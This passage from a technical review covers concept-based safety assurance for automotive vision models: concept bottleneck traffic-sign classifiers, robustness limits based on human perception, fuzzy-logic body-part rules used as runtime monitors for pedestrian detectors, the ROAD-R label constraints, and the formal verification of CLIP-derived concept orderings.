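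Speed-limit signs have the same weakness, and the consequences could be worse. If the modules miss the 3 on a 30 km/h sign, they detect only a round white sign with a red border and a 0. That is equally close to the signs for 20, 30, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 km/h, which all have the same shape.

The tie arises partly because the example rounds each output to 0 or 1. If the construction-site module gives a score of 0.3 and the other symbol modules give less, the scores still favour roadwork. Let sₖ be the score for the symbol of warning sign k, and D the sum of all symbol scores. If the modules are certain about colour, border and shape, adding up the differences between scores and table entries gives:

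- distance to the single-symbol warning sign k = D + 1 − 2sₖ
- distance to Yield with one triangle concept = D
- distance to Yield with two triangle concepts = D + 2

With one triangle concept, Roadwork is closer than Yield only if its symbol score is above 0.5, so unrounded scores have no advantage over rounded ones. With two triangle concepts, any symbol score is enough to make Roadwork closer than Yield, and the classifier picks the sign with the highest symbol score.

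Heidemann compared rounded and unrounded scores on the test images, using the split concepts. The nearest-centroid classifier was 96.01% accurate with rounded scores and 97.66% accurate with unrounded ones, a difference of about 208 images. Broken ties probably account for some of this difference, but Heidemann does not list the errors by type. The random forest reached 97.04% and the decision tree 96.27% at best, so the nearest-centroid classifier, which needs no training, did best.

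Costa de Araujo and colleagues rounded their scores to avoid leakage, which occurs when a label predictor learns to exploit stray information in the scores. Leakage is much less of a concern here because Heidemann's nearest-centroid step only measures distances to a fixed table.

If the symbol is so blurred that no module gives a useful score, the classifier should output all the tied signs. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) propose a classifier that can do this in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*. On a separate set of labelled images, they measure how far each image's concept vector lies from the row of its correct class, and find a distance that covers, say, 95% of the images. For a new image, the classifier outputs every class within that distance. The true class is then in the output at least 95% of the time, provided the new images resemble the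 labelled ones.

For the roadwork sign without its symbol, a limit between 1 and 2 would give the fourteen warning signs and exclude Yield. A limit below 1 would give an empty set, which the system can treat as "not recognised". The assistant could prompt the driver in both cases, though some prompts would be unnecessary. However, the 95% is an average over all classes, so the output may include "roadwork" for fewer than 95% of roadwork signs.

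### Testing and replacing one module

Heidemann scores each module by its balanced accuracy, the average of two shares:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (recall + share of images without the concept in which the module does not detect it)

Unlike ordinary accuracy, balanced accuracy shows when a module misses a rare concept. The arrow pointing to the bottom left appears in only 90 of the 12,630 test images, but a module that never detected it would have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

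The modules average 97.55%. The best, for the word on the stop sign, reaches 99.996%, and the worst, for the bottom-left arrow, reaches 83.333%. A module would score 83.333% if it detected 60 of the 90 arrows and gave no false alarms. The dataset contains 30 images of each physical sign, so the module may have detected the arrow in every image of two signs and missed it in every image of a third. Heidemann does not report the errors in enough detail to confirm this.

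A balanced accuracy can also hide which kind of error a module makes. A module that scores 95% might miss 10% of the arrows (9 images) or falsely detect an arrow in 10% of the other images (1,254). A safety requirement should set separate limits for the two kinds of error.

Heidemann then improved four of the modules that scored below 96%, using training images from collections of African, Arabic and Belgian traffic signs. Each module could use every collection that contained its concept. This is easier than adding data to an ordinary classifier, because the foreign collections need neither the same classes nor annotations for the other 43 concepts. Heidemann trained each module ten times with different random starting values, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation of the balanced accuracy. The number of physical signs is the number of images divided by the 30 images per sign.

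| Concept | Test images with the concept | Physical signs | German data only | With added data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention symbol | 390 | 13 | 91.05 ± 1.67% | 95.52 ± 1.17% |
| Arrow bottom left | 90 | 3 | 84.45 ± 3.15% | 89.17 ± 5.82% |
| Curve left | 60 | 2 | 93.73 ± 10.43% | 96.75 ± 7.06% |
| Roundabout arrow | 90 | 3 | 95.67 ± 2.76% | 97.58 ± 1.22% |

All four means rose, but only the gain for the attention symbol is convincing. Heidemann describes the other three as a trend. The test for "curve left" uses two physical signs, and a module that completely misses one of them drops to 75%. A few such runs out of the ten would produce a spread about as large as the one in the table. More runs would not solve the problem, since they would all use the same two signs.

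With the four improved modules, the accuracy of the final label rose from 97.66% to 97.83%. This amounts to about 21 more correctly classified images, and the dataset contains more images than that of a single physical sign. Heidemann reports no spread for this comparison and selected the four modules by their scores on the same test images, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The plain network of Costa de Araujo and colleagues averaged 99.06%, but the set-ups differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

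The experiment is better evidence for the method of repair than for the size of the improvement. The 40 untouched modules gave the same outputs as before, so their test results remained valid. The label still depends on all 44 modules, so a developer has to repeat the label test after replacing any of them. Repeating it takes little computation, because the developer can store the outputs of the unchanged modules and run only the new ones.

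### Changes that people would not notice or mind

All these scores come from one fixed set of photographs, so a module can do well on them and still fail to detect the red border when the light fades slightly. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) addresses this concern by requiring a vision component's output to stay the same when a change to the image does not affect people's judgement.

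To apply the requirement, testers need to know how much change people tolerate. Hu and colleagues measure the visual change Δv with an existing index of how much visual information survives in the altered image. Δv ranges from 0, when the change is invisible or improves the image, to 1, when no visual information is left. Δv is a better measure than the image filter's settings because the same increase in brightness can ruin a bright photograph and improve a dark one.

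About 2,000 people, recruited online, saw images for 0.2 seconds each and decided whether they showed a car. The images had undergone one of eight changes, such as frost, blur, noise or lower contrast. For each change, the team found the Δv at which people's answers became significantly worse. They then set two requirements, with t₁ and t₂ as the limits of what people tolerate:

- Correctness: accuracy on changed images with Δv ≤ t₁ must be at least as high as on the originals.
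- Consistency: the share of labels that stay the same for Δv ≤ t₂ must be at least as high as for barely visible changes.

Testers can check the consistency requirement without correct labels, so they can also use unannotated images from the road. Both limits depend on the type of image. Frost began to reduce people's accuracy at a Δv of 0.84 on ordinary photographs, but at 0.61 on the tiny images in another collection. A developer of a sign classifier would therefore have to run a new experiment with sign images.

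None of the 13 networks in the study met the requirements at 95% confidence, but this result makes them look worse than they were. A network passed only if its estimated loss plus a margin for sampling error was zero or less. For one standard network under noise, the estimated loss in accuracy was 0.45 percentage points and the margin was about 1 point. To pass with that margin, the network would have had to be a full point more accurate on noisy images than on the originals, which was impossible because its accuracy on the originals was already 99.53%. The estimated losses, which are more informative than the pass/fail results, were around half a percentage point or less on the ordinary photographs and up to 8 points on the tiny ones.

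The same group later dropped the tolerance limit and averaged performance over the whole range from no change to complete distortion. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, collected answers from 7,718 people on 14 kinds of change and 16 categories of object. No network matched human accuracy over the full range, and the gaps were largest for blur. The three best networks matched or exceeded people in consistency under noise.

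### Stability of a single concept

Both studies tested final labels. Applying their requirements to a single concept, such as "red border", is an extension that neither team tested. For a concept k and one kind of image change, the measure could be

stability(k) = (changed images in which the module still gives the output it gave for the original) / (all changed images)

counting only images that contain the concept and whose Δv is within the limit that people tolerate for k. Without the restriction to images that contain the concept, the many images without it would dominate the result for a rare symbol. Stability also has to accompany recall, because a module that never detects anything is perfectly stable.

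The tolerance limit also has to be specific to the concept. People can probably still recognise a triangle through frost that makes the symbol unreadable, so the triangle module should have to withstand more frost. Some changes alter the concept itself. A strong colour shift leaves a triangle intact but can mean that people no longer call a yellow sign yellow. Mirroring turns "curve left" into "curve right", and turning the image upside down swaps Heidemann's two triangle concepts. Hu and colleagues' Δv does not cover mirroring or rotation, because the index behind it works only for changes such as noise, blur and brightness.

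The human experiments would be the main expense. Hu and colleagues collected 40,000 answers about changed photographs on one question, whether an image shows a car. Doing the same for 44 concepts would take 1.76 million answers, so a developer would probably start with the four concepts of the roadwork sign.

Researchers have begun to measure the stability of concepts, but without human tolerance limits. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) compares the set of concepts that a model detects in a clean image with the set it detects in a corrupted version. The score is the number of concepts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For an existing type of concept model, the score fell as low as 0.3 under noise. It covers all the concepts at once, so it does not show which ones changed. For example, a roadwork sign gets 3/4 whether the model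 stops detecting its symbol or its white main colour.

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, argue for deliberately seeking small image changes that violate a stated property of the concepts, not only changes that alter the final label. Such a search can find weaknesses that random noise or frost would rarely trigger.

In *Interpretable but Fragile*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to alter bird pictures, in some tests by switching selected concepts on or off. They found that the number of concepts that changed did not fully account for changes in the predicted species. They also did not find concept bottleneck models to be generally more robust than ordinary networks.

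The distance table shows which traffic-sign concepts need the strictest stability requirement. With Heidemann's split concepts, a roadwork sign that loses only its white colour, red border or triangle is still closest to its own row. If it loses only its symbol, its own row ties for closest with those of thirteen other signs. A developer who can run the human experiment for only one concept should therefore choose the construction-site symbol.

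## Pedestrian detectors checked against rules about body parts

Both traffic-sign classifiers output concepts by design. A typical pedestrian detector outputs only boxes labelled "person", each with a confidence score, and gives no information about arms or eyes. Engineers can still test such a detector against concept criteria by attaching concept probes to its inner layers. Gesina Schwalbe, then at the car-parts supplier Continental, and several co-authors worked out how to do this, first with speed-limit signs and then with people.

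### Digits inside a speed-limit classifier

*Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) proposes a template in Goal Structuring Notation for the safety case of a neural network. To argue that systematic faults are improbable, the developer has to show that the network performs safely on a representative test set, withstands small changes to its input, and uses the correct concepts and relations. One goal under the last claim is "NN uses essential concepts". The paper gives the example of speed-limit signs, which a network can tell apart only if it can detect and distinguish digits.

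They tested whether a probe could measure this. Their classifier covered 15 of the 43 classes in the German traffic-sign dataset, with 98.2% accuracy. The probe read the output of the classifier's third convolutional layer through a small window and predicted whether the window was centred on a given digit. The window had to cover the whole digit, because the lower halves of a 3 and a 5 look the same.

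The authors graded the probe by its overlap score, also known as intersection over union:

overlap = (pixels in both the predicted and the true area) / (pixels in at least one of them)

They add up the pixels over all test images before dividing. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that marks only wrong places scores 0.

The best probe for the digit 3 averaged 0.473 over ten runs. Other probes for the same digit in the same classifier differed only in their training, but scored as low as 0.011. With one common loss function, the score was 0.094 from a random start and 0.473 if the probe was first trained to distinguish windows with the digit from windows without it. A low score can mean that the developer trained the probe badly, so a safety case that reports one should describe what else the developer tried.

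As with any probe, a good score would not show that the network *uses* the digits, which the goal requires. Schwalbe and Schels mention that use could be measured by checking how the network's output responds when the layer's output shifts in the direction of the probe's weights, but their experiment did not include this check.

### Probes for eyes and limbs

Schwalbe's dissertation, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), gives "eyes usually belong to an obstacle" as an example of a safety requirement that nobody can check on an ordinary detector, because the detector has no output for eyes.

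Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, supplied the missing outputs for two existing detectors by training probes for eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle. The detectors, EfficientDet D1 and Mask R-CNN, were left unchanged. Mask R-CNN is about three times as large as EfficientDet D1. The images came from COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, so most were not taken from a car.

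A detector's inner layer outputs a grid with a list of numbers in each cell. In each cell, the probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. These values form a coarse map of where, say, an arm is, and the team enlarged this map to the size of the image.

| Body part | Mask R-CNN, threshold 0.5 | Mask R-CNN, best threshold | EfficientDet, threshold 0.5 | EfficientDet, best threshold |
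|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.424 | 0.436 | 0.296 | 0.340 |
| Leg | 0.264 | 0.326 | 0.246 | 0.310 |
| Arm | 0.254 | 0.330 | 0.242 | 0.305 |
| Ankle | 0.132 | 0.210 | 0.059 | 0.142 |
| Wrist | 0.119 | 0.184 | 0.069 | 0.150 |

These overlap scores are low. If a probe marks an area the same size as the true one, a score of 0.254 means 41% of the marked pixels are correct, and a score of 0.059 means 11%. For comparison, the detectors' own "person" areas score 0.810 (Mask R-CNN) and 0.684 (EfficientDet).

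Part of the reason is that the true areas are small and crude. COCO's annotators marked only the joints, so the team drew a circle at each joint and a line along each limb, both 5% of the person's height wide. For a person 200 pixels tall, the ankle is a circle 10 pixels across. A probe that drew this circle at the right size but 5 pixels too far left would score only 0.24. Such a small shift does little harm to a rule about body parts unless it moves the ankle outside the person's box.

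A more serious problem is that the team trained and tested each probe only on images that contain its body part. The scores include false detections elsewhere in those images, but they don't measure how often the arm probe detects an arm in an image of an empty street or a dog. Measuring that requires images without the body part, just as measuring the precision of the roadwork concepts requires images without those concepts.

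### The rule as a number between 0 and 1

The rule is "Heads and limbs belong to a person". For a pixel p, it becomes

F(p) = (body part at p) → (person at p)

In ordinary logic, an if-then statement is false only if the first part is true and the second is false. Here, the rule is broken when a pixel has a body part but no person, which suggests that the detector missed someone. The team also defined a looser version that allows the person to be near the pixel, but used the stricter one in the main experiments because it needs less memory.

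Probes and detectors output confidences, which ordinary logic can use only after rounding them to true or false. Fuzzy logic allows truth values between 0 and 1. One variant, product logic, defines "x or y" as x + y − xy and "if a then b" as 1 − a + ab.

Take a pixel where the arm probe outputs 0.7, the wrist probe 0.4 and the other probes 0. The pixel lies inside one weak "person" box with a score of 0.2, so its person value is 0.2. The calculation is:

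1. Body part: a = 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.82
2. Person: b = 0.2
3. Truth of the rule: F = 1 − 0.82 + 0.82 × 0.2 = 0.344
4. Alarm value: M = 1 − F = 0.656

The alarm value simplifies to a × (1 − b), so it is high only where a body part is likely and a person is not. Other logics give different values for the same pixel:

| Logic | Body part | Truth of the rule | Alarm value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.82 | 0.344 | 0.656 |
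| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Gödel | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| True/false, threshold 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the arm probe's output drops from 0.7 to 0.45, the alarm value in true/false logic falls from 1 to 0, because neither probe reaches the threshold. In product logic it falls only to 0.536.

The definition of "if-then" also matters. A common alternative sets the rule's truth to b/a whenever b is smaller than a. On an empty patch of road with a body-part value of 0.02 and a person value of 0.01, the rule would be only half true, whereas the definition above gives 0.98. Schwalbe and colleagues tried both and found that the alternative caused many false alarms.

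### Whether 0.7 means 70%

These calculations assume that the probes are calibrated. If an arm probe is calibrated, about 70% of the pixels to which it gives 0.7 show an arm. To check this, testers group the pixels by output and compare each group's average output with the share of its pixels that show an arm. The expected calibration error is the average gap between these two values, weighted by group size, and the maximum calibration error is the largest gap.

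The average gap can be misleading. With Dice loss, which rewards overlap, the probes on Mask R-CNN had an average gap of 0.010 but a largest gap of 0.621. Nearly all pixels are background, where an output close to 0 is right, so large errors in the few pixels that matter barely change the average. With ordinary cross-entropy loss, which scores each pixel separately, the largest gap was 0.146.

After training, the team also applied a Laplace approximation, which replaces the probe's single set of weights with a range of plausible sets and averages their outputs. This makes overconfident outputs less extreme. For the cross-entropy probes, it reduced the largest gap only from 0.146 to 0.140, so the choice of loss mattered far more than this correction.

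### Searching for odd images

With the rule in this form, a developer can rank test images by how badly they violate it and look at the worst ones. The team did this by hand and found three patterns. When an obstacle or the person's own limbs split the visible body into pieces, Mask R-CNN sometimes drew a box that was too small. Mask R-CNN also seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered.

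This is the least demanding use of the rule, because someone looks at every selected image, so a probe's false detection wastes only a little time. It can also lead directly to a remedy. One suggestion is to add training images of people partly hidden by obstacles.

### Why both detectors score close to 1

The global consistency score used to compare the detectors is the truth of the rule averaged over all pixels of all test images. With product logic and calibrated probes, Mask R-CNN scores 0.991 and EfficientDet 0.977. Both scores have to be high because the rule is automatically true wherever there is no body part, so a photograph of an empty street scores almost 1 regardless of the detector's quality.

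Suppose the average body-part value over all pixels is 5%. A detector that never reports a person has b = 0 everywhere, so its average alarm value is 5% and its consistency is 0.95. A more informative measure counts only the body parts:

covered share = (sum of a × b over all pixels) / (sum of a over all pixels)

On the same assumption, the covered share is 82% for Mask R-CNN (1 − 0.009 / 0.05) and 54% for EfficientDet (1 − 0.023 / 0.05). The paper does not report the actual body-part average, so these percentages only illustrate how large a difference the global scores can hide.

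Schwalbe and colleagues point out that an average over a whole image gives high values if the condition applies to only a small region, and they recommend averaging over that region alone. In their search for odd images, they left out pixels with an alarm value of 0.001 or less, but the global score includes them.

The score also depends on the probes. A probe that never detects anything gives a perfect score of 1, and calibrating the probes lowered EfficientDet's score from 0.982 to 0.977 without any change to the detector. The ranking is more robust than the values, since EfficientDet scored worse under every version of the rule that the team tried. But EfficientDet also has the lower overlap for "person", so in this comparison the consistency score only confirmed the ranking from an ordinary test.

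### Raising an alarm

The rule can be checked on the road, where there are no correct labels, because it does not need them. The team's monitor averages the alarm values in every window of 33 by 33 pixels, about the size of a head in these images, and raises an alarm if the highest average exceeds a threshold. In the test, an image counted as faulty if at least half the pixels in one such window lay in an annotated person's box that the detector had failed to cover.

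One measure of such a monitor is the AUC, the probability that a random faulty image gets a higher alarm value than a random image without a fault. Guessing gives 0.5. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), depends on the alarm threshold.

| | Mask R-CNN, true/false logic | Mask R-CNN, fuzzy and calibrated | EfficientDet, true/false logic | EfficientDet, fuzzy and calibrated |
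|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.619 | 0.632 | 0.671 | 0.695 |
| F1 at threshold 0.5 | 0.146 | 0.295 | 0.421 | 0.592 |
| F1 at the best threshold | 0.455 | 0.461 | 0.749 | 0.755 |

The fuzzy columns use Łukasiewicz logic, and product logic gives nearly the same AUC. Fuzzy logic helps a lot if nobody tunes the threshold and very little otherwise.

An AUC of 0.63 or 0.70 is not much better than guessing. The paper nevertheless describes EfficientDet's balance between precision and recall as acceptable, with a recall of at least 0.98 at a precision of at least 0.60. Whether this is good depends on the share of images that are faulty, because a monitor that raises an alarm on every image has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to that share.

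The paper gives this share as 27.7%, which fits Mask R-CNN. At that share, a monitor that always raises an alarm has an F1 of 0.434, only slightly below the best result in the table. Its F10, a variant of F1 that strongly favours recall, is 0.975. This equals the best F10 the team reports for any version of the monitor on Mask R-CNN.

The share of faulty images must be higher for EfficientDet, which misses more people. If 27.7% of the images were faulty, the reported recall and precision would imply an AUC above 0.73, but the best AUC in the paper is 0.696. Raising an alarm on every image would match its best F10 of 0.993 if 57% to 60% of the images were faulty. In that case, a precision of 0.60 at a recall of 0.98 is barely better than constant alarms.

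A strict threshold makes the monitor more useful. For EfficientDet, the reported precision is at least 0.95 at a recall of at least 0.1. If about 1,560 of the 2,693 test images were faulty, this monitor would find about 156 of them, with about 8 false alarms. It would miss nine in ten faulty images, but its alarms would be reliable enough for a car to act on.

The team also tested the reverse rule, "A person should have a body part", which is meant to detect boxes with nobody in them. It applies once to each predicted person, so background pixels cannot inflate the result. Empty boxes were rare (1.60% of Mask R-CNN's boxes and 0.03% of EfficientDet's), and even at the best threshold F1 was only about 0.25 for Mask R-CNN and 0.12 for EfficientDet. The team reports better results for larger boxes, and warns that rules based on anatomical assumptions can lead to unfair safety guarantees. A person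 whose limbs are missing or hidden under a long coat is more likely to break this rule.

### When the probe is wrong

When the arm probe fires outside every "person" box, the alarm value is the same whether the detector missed someone, the probe misclassified a dog's leg as an arm, or the probe's coarse map extends a few pixels beyond a correct box.

In an invented example, a detector misses someone in 100 of 1,000 images, and the probes find a limb in 60 of those 100. They also falsely detect a limb outside every box in 90 of the other 900 images, or 10%. So 60 of the 150 alarms are right, or 40%. If a better detector misses someone in only 20 images and the probes have the same error rates, 12 of 110 alarms are right, or 11%. Improving the detector makes the alarms less trustworthy unless the probes improve too. This may be one reason the monitor had lower precision on Mask R-CNN, the better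 of the two detectors.

The probes read the detector's own inner layers, so the monitor can find a person missing from the final output only if that person's limbs are still detectable in those layers. If a person in dark clothes at night leaves no trace there, the probes miss them too, and the monitor raises no alarm.

Probes of this kind may work less well in road scenes. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They tested probes for more than 50 kinds of object on seven networks and compared the overlap on each type of background with the overlap on random backgrounds. On roads and crosswalks, the overlap was 9.7% lower for street signs, 6.8% lower for cars and 2.3% lower for people.

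Individual values are uncertain, since the test used only 10 or 20 original images per concept, and with another way of computing the probes, overlap for people rose slightly on road scenes. The test also used whole objects as concepts, not body parts. Still, overlap fell on road scenes for most of the objects, surprisingly including street signs.

The study also describes how a developer can look for the cause of a weakness by retraining the probe on images with random backgrounds. If the weakness disappears, it came from the probe's training images; if it remains, it may lie in the network itself. In the study, replacing each background once was enough to give useful results, so the check takes little extra work. A developer who wants to use body-part probes in a car should first run this check with road backgrounds.

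A monitor can also work without trained probes. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes one that compares the current image with a target example by measuring the distance between their embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that a pretrained network produces from an image. This method avoids the probe's error but introduces a different one, because two images can have similar embeddings and still differ in the property the rule is about.

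### Rules about labels the model already outputs

A rule that uses only the model's own outputs avoids the uncertainty about the probes. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) contains 243 such rules for a dataset of 22 driving videos. A model for this dataset draws boxes around road users and traffic lights and gives each box any of 41 labels for the object's type, action and location.

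Most of the rules, 214 of them, state that two labels exclude each other. For example, a traffic light cannot be both red and green. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives another example, "A traffic light cannot turn left". A further 27 are if-then rules, such as "if something is crossing, then it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". Of the remaining two, one requires every box to have at least one label for the kind of road user or traffic light, and the other requires every box except those for traffic lights to have a location label. Together, the rules reduce the number of possible label combinations from about 2.2 trillion to just under five million.

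Giunchiglia and colleagues tested six video models, and more than 90% of each model's predictions broke at least one rule. Empty cases affect this figure, as they do the near-perfect consistency of the pedestrian detectors. A box with no labels satisfies every exclusion and every if-then rule but breaks the two rules that require a label. The team reports that most predictions broke roughly two rules, as empty predictions would, so the 90% may consist largely of missing labels rather than contradictions. Some contradictions did occur, since all six models labelled at least one traffic light both red and green.

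A model's consistency can therefore look excellent or terrible depending on whether the rules penalise an empty output. A safety case should report results for the two kinds of rule separately and, for if-then rules, count only cases where the "if" part is true.

The results also show that a more accurate model can be less consistent. The RCGRU model had a higher detection score than the C2D model (30.78 versus 27.57 out of 100) but broke more rules, so a developer could not have predicted from the detection scores which was more consistent.

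### Forcing the outputs to obey

Developers can also use rules to change a model. Giunchiglia and colleagues added a training penalty for broken rules, calculated with the same fuzzy logics as the body-part rule. The penalty raised most detection scores slightly but did not significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke rules. A 2025 survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describes a similar method called MOD-CL for detectors that give each box several labels.

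The team also corrected the models' outputs with a program that searched for a permitted combination of labels as close as possible to each prediction. Every model's detection score fell slightly when the program minimised the number of changed labels, but no score fell when it was set to change first the labels on which the model was less reliable.

After this correction, every prediction obeys all 243 rules. But RCGRU's detection score stayed at 30.78, even though at least 92% of its predictions had broken a rule before. When the training penalty was also used, the score rose to 31.81, with almost all of the gain due to the penalty. If a model labels a traffic light both red and green, the program removes one of the labels, and it may remove the wrong one. Rule consistency is always 100% after correction, so it is no longer evidence about the model. A safety case has to report the consistency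 of the uncorrected outputs.

Enforcement also makes errors in the rules more dangerous. Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only rules that every annotated box in the videos obeyed, so a rule can be wrong in situations the videos do not contain. None of the 41 labels is for an animal. If a deer crosses the road, the corrected model must either label it a pedestrian or a cyclist or not report that it is crossing.

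In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure errors of this kind in rules that language models translate from plain text into logic. They count the combinations of labels that both the translated rule and an expert's rule allow, and those that only one allows. A translated rule lets some invalid outputs through if it is too permissive, and blocks some correct ones if it is too strict and the system enforces it. They found that the translations were often similar to the experts' rules, though their quality depended on how much detail the plain-text description contained.

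Later work applies consistency checks to driving models that write out their reasoning before choosing a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that compare the written reasoning with the chosen path. The best type of monitor, which also received the car's position relative to the lanes, reached F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.82, depending on which model judged the match. False alarms were common, and some unsafe paths matched the reasoning, which left no inconsistency to detect.

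## An image classifier formally verified against an ordering of concepts

A test on photographs, like the one for the body-part rule, cannot prove that the model will follow the rule on other photographs. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) tried to prove concept rules for whole regions of a classifier's inner representation, which contain infinitely many points. They took their concepts from text, so they didn't need the annotated images used to train concept probes. Their proofs cover very little, partly because of how they chose the regions.

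### An ordering in place of a threshold

Their specification language has two basic statements. "predict(truck)" means that the classifier outputs "truck", and "wheels > ears" means that wheels are more strongly present in the image than ears. The usual logical connectives turn these into rules such as

predict(truck) → wheels > ears

The classifier breaks this rule if it labels an image "truck" when the concept "ears" scores at least as high as "wheels". Mangal and colleagues take obeying the rule as a sign that the classifier outputs "truck" for the right reasons.

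An ordering needs no threshold for when a concept counts as present, but it also doesn't require wheels to be present. A photograph of an empty field labelled "truck" satisfies the ordering if it scores slightly higher for wheels than for ears.

The team derived its orderings from RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, in which people had annotated 18 attributes. An attribute counted as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the training images in that class had it. Trucks have six relevant attributes (wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall), and pairing each with the 12 irrelevant ones gives 72 orderings, out of 522 for all ten classes. The team expects domain experts to write the orderings in practice, which would make the annotations unnecessary.

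The three attributes relevant to cars (wheels, metallic and rectangular) are also relevant to trucks, so 36 of the 72 truck orderings apply to cars. If the classifier labels a car "truck", it can obey all 36 while recognising every concept correctly. These orderings can reveal the error when a cat is labelled "truck", but not when a car is. Similarly, if a classifier misses the symbol on a roadwork sign, the remaining concepts could still describe a valid yield sign.

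### Concept directions from text

The strength of a concept comes from CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images and their captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding of 512 numbers, and training brings the embeddings of an image and its caption close together. The measure of closeness is the cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

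which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The team computed a direction for "wheels" by putting the word into about 70 caption templates, such as "a blurry photo of a …", and averaging the resulting text embeddings. An image's score for wheels is the cosine similarity between its embedding and this average. The templates suit nouns better than adjectives. Only six end in "object", so "metallic" produces a few sensible captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and many ungrammatical ones, such as "a doodle of a metallic".

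CLIP can also classify images without further training by choosing the class whose caption best matches the image. This method was 98.79% accurate on the RIVAL10 test images, compared with 96.73% for the classifier to be verified, a ResNet18.

The ResNet18 has its own inner representation, also 512 numbers long, in which the text directions mean nothing. Mangal and colleagues therefore learned an affine map from this representation, w, to CLIP's image embedding, z:

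z = Mw + d

They chose the matrix M and the vector d to minimise the average squared distance between the mapped representation and CLIP's own embedding of the same training image. On test images, the map accounted for 78.6% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings (R² = 0.786). The other 21.4% may be information that the ResNet18 never extracted or that it holds in a form a linear map cannot recover. The overall R² does not show how well the map preserves any single concept, such as wheels.

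With the learned map, each ordering becomes a comparison between two linear functions of the ResNet18's inner-layer activations. These functions are effectively concept probes whose weights come from captions instead of annotated examples.

### The share of images that obey

Before proving anything, the team checked whether the scores made sense. The satisfaction probability of an ordering is

(test images of the class for which the ordering holds) / (all test images of the class)

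It was consistently high for trucks, except for orderings with "text". The pattern was similar for cars, and similar whether the scores came directly from CLIP or through the map.

A low value may occur because the caption direction is poor, the map loses the concept, the ResNet18 does not detect it, or the ordering itself is unreasonable. Since "text" also did badly with CLIP alone, the map and the ResNet18 cannot fully explain its low value.

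A high value is hard to interpret without a comparison. If "wheels > ears" held for 98% of trucks and also for 95% of cats, the 98% would be little evidence about trucks, because the direction for wheels might lie closer than the direction for ears to photographs in general. Measuring each ordering on classes where it should fail would show whether this is the case, much as measuring concept precision requires images without the concept.

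### Searching a region for a counterexample

To check the ordering formally, a solver searches a chosen region for a representation that the classifier labels "truck" but that scores higher for ears than for wheels. If none exists, the ordering is proved for that region.

The team used only orderings that hold on more than 95% of the class's training images. When they checked CLIP itself, this left 37 of the 72 orderings for trucks and 32 of the 45 for cars.

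The region is a box with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each of the 512 numbers. Let A and b be the weights and offsets of the ResNet18's last layer, and q(ears) and q(wheels) the two concept directions scaled to length 1. The solver then has to make ε as large as possible, subject to four conditions:

1. lᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i, so w lies in the box.
2. (A_truck − A_k) · w + b_truck − b_k ≥ 0 for every other class k, so the classifier outputs "truck".
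3. z = Mw + d, the map into CLIP's space.
4. z · q(ears) ≥ z · q(wheels) + ε, so ears beat wheels by at least ε.

A positive ε means the solver has found a counterexample. All four conditions are linear. Cosine similarity is not linear, but both similarities in the fourth condition have the length of z in the denominator, so it cancels. The last layer of this ResNet18 is also linear, and the solver does not need to handle the many earlier layers. The solver took at most a few seconds on each problem.

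An invented example with two numbers instead of 512 shows how a counterexample can arise. Suppose the classifier outputs "truck" if w₁ ≥ w₂ and "cat" otherwise, and the score for ears minus the score for wheels is 1.2w₂ − w₁. Two truck photographs have the representations (2, 1) and (5, 4). The differences in score are −0.8 and −0.2, so wheels score higher than ears in both, as the ordering requires for trucks. The smallest box around the two representations runs from 2 to 5 in w₁ and 1 to 4 in w₂. It also contains (4, 4), where the classifier outputs "truck" but ears score 0.8 higher than wheels. The ordering fails in the box, although there may be no photograph that produces that point.

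### Three ways to choose the box

Mangal and colleagues did not try to prove the orderings for every possible input, since most combinations of pixel values are not meaningful images. They defined the boxes by the smallest and largest value of each number over a set of images, and tried three sets:

- **A1:** all images that the ResNet18 labels as the class.
- **A2:** only those that it labels correctly.
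- **A3:** groups of images that share a pattern of neuron activity, each with its own box. This gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

The third approach uses rules inferred from neuron activations. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that infers such rules and can also tag a model's behaviour on new inputs as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

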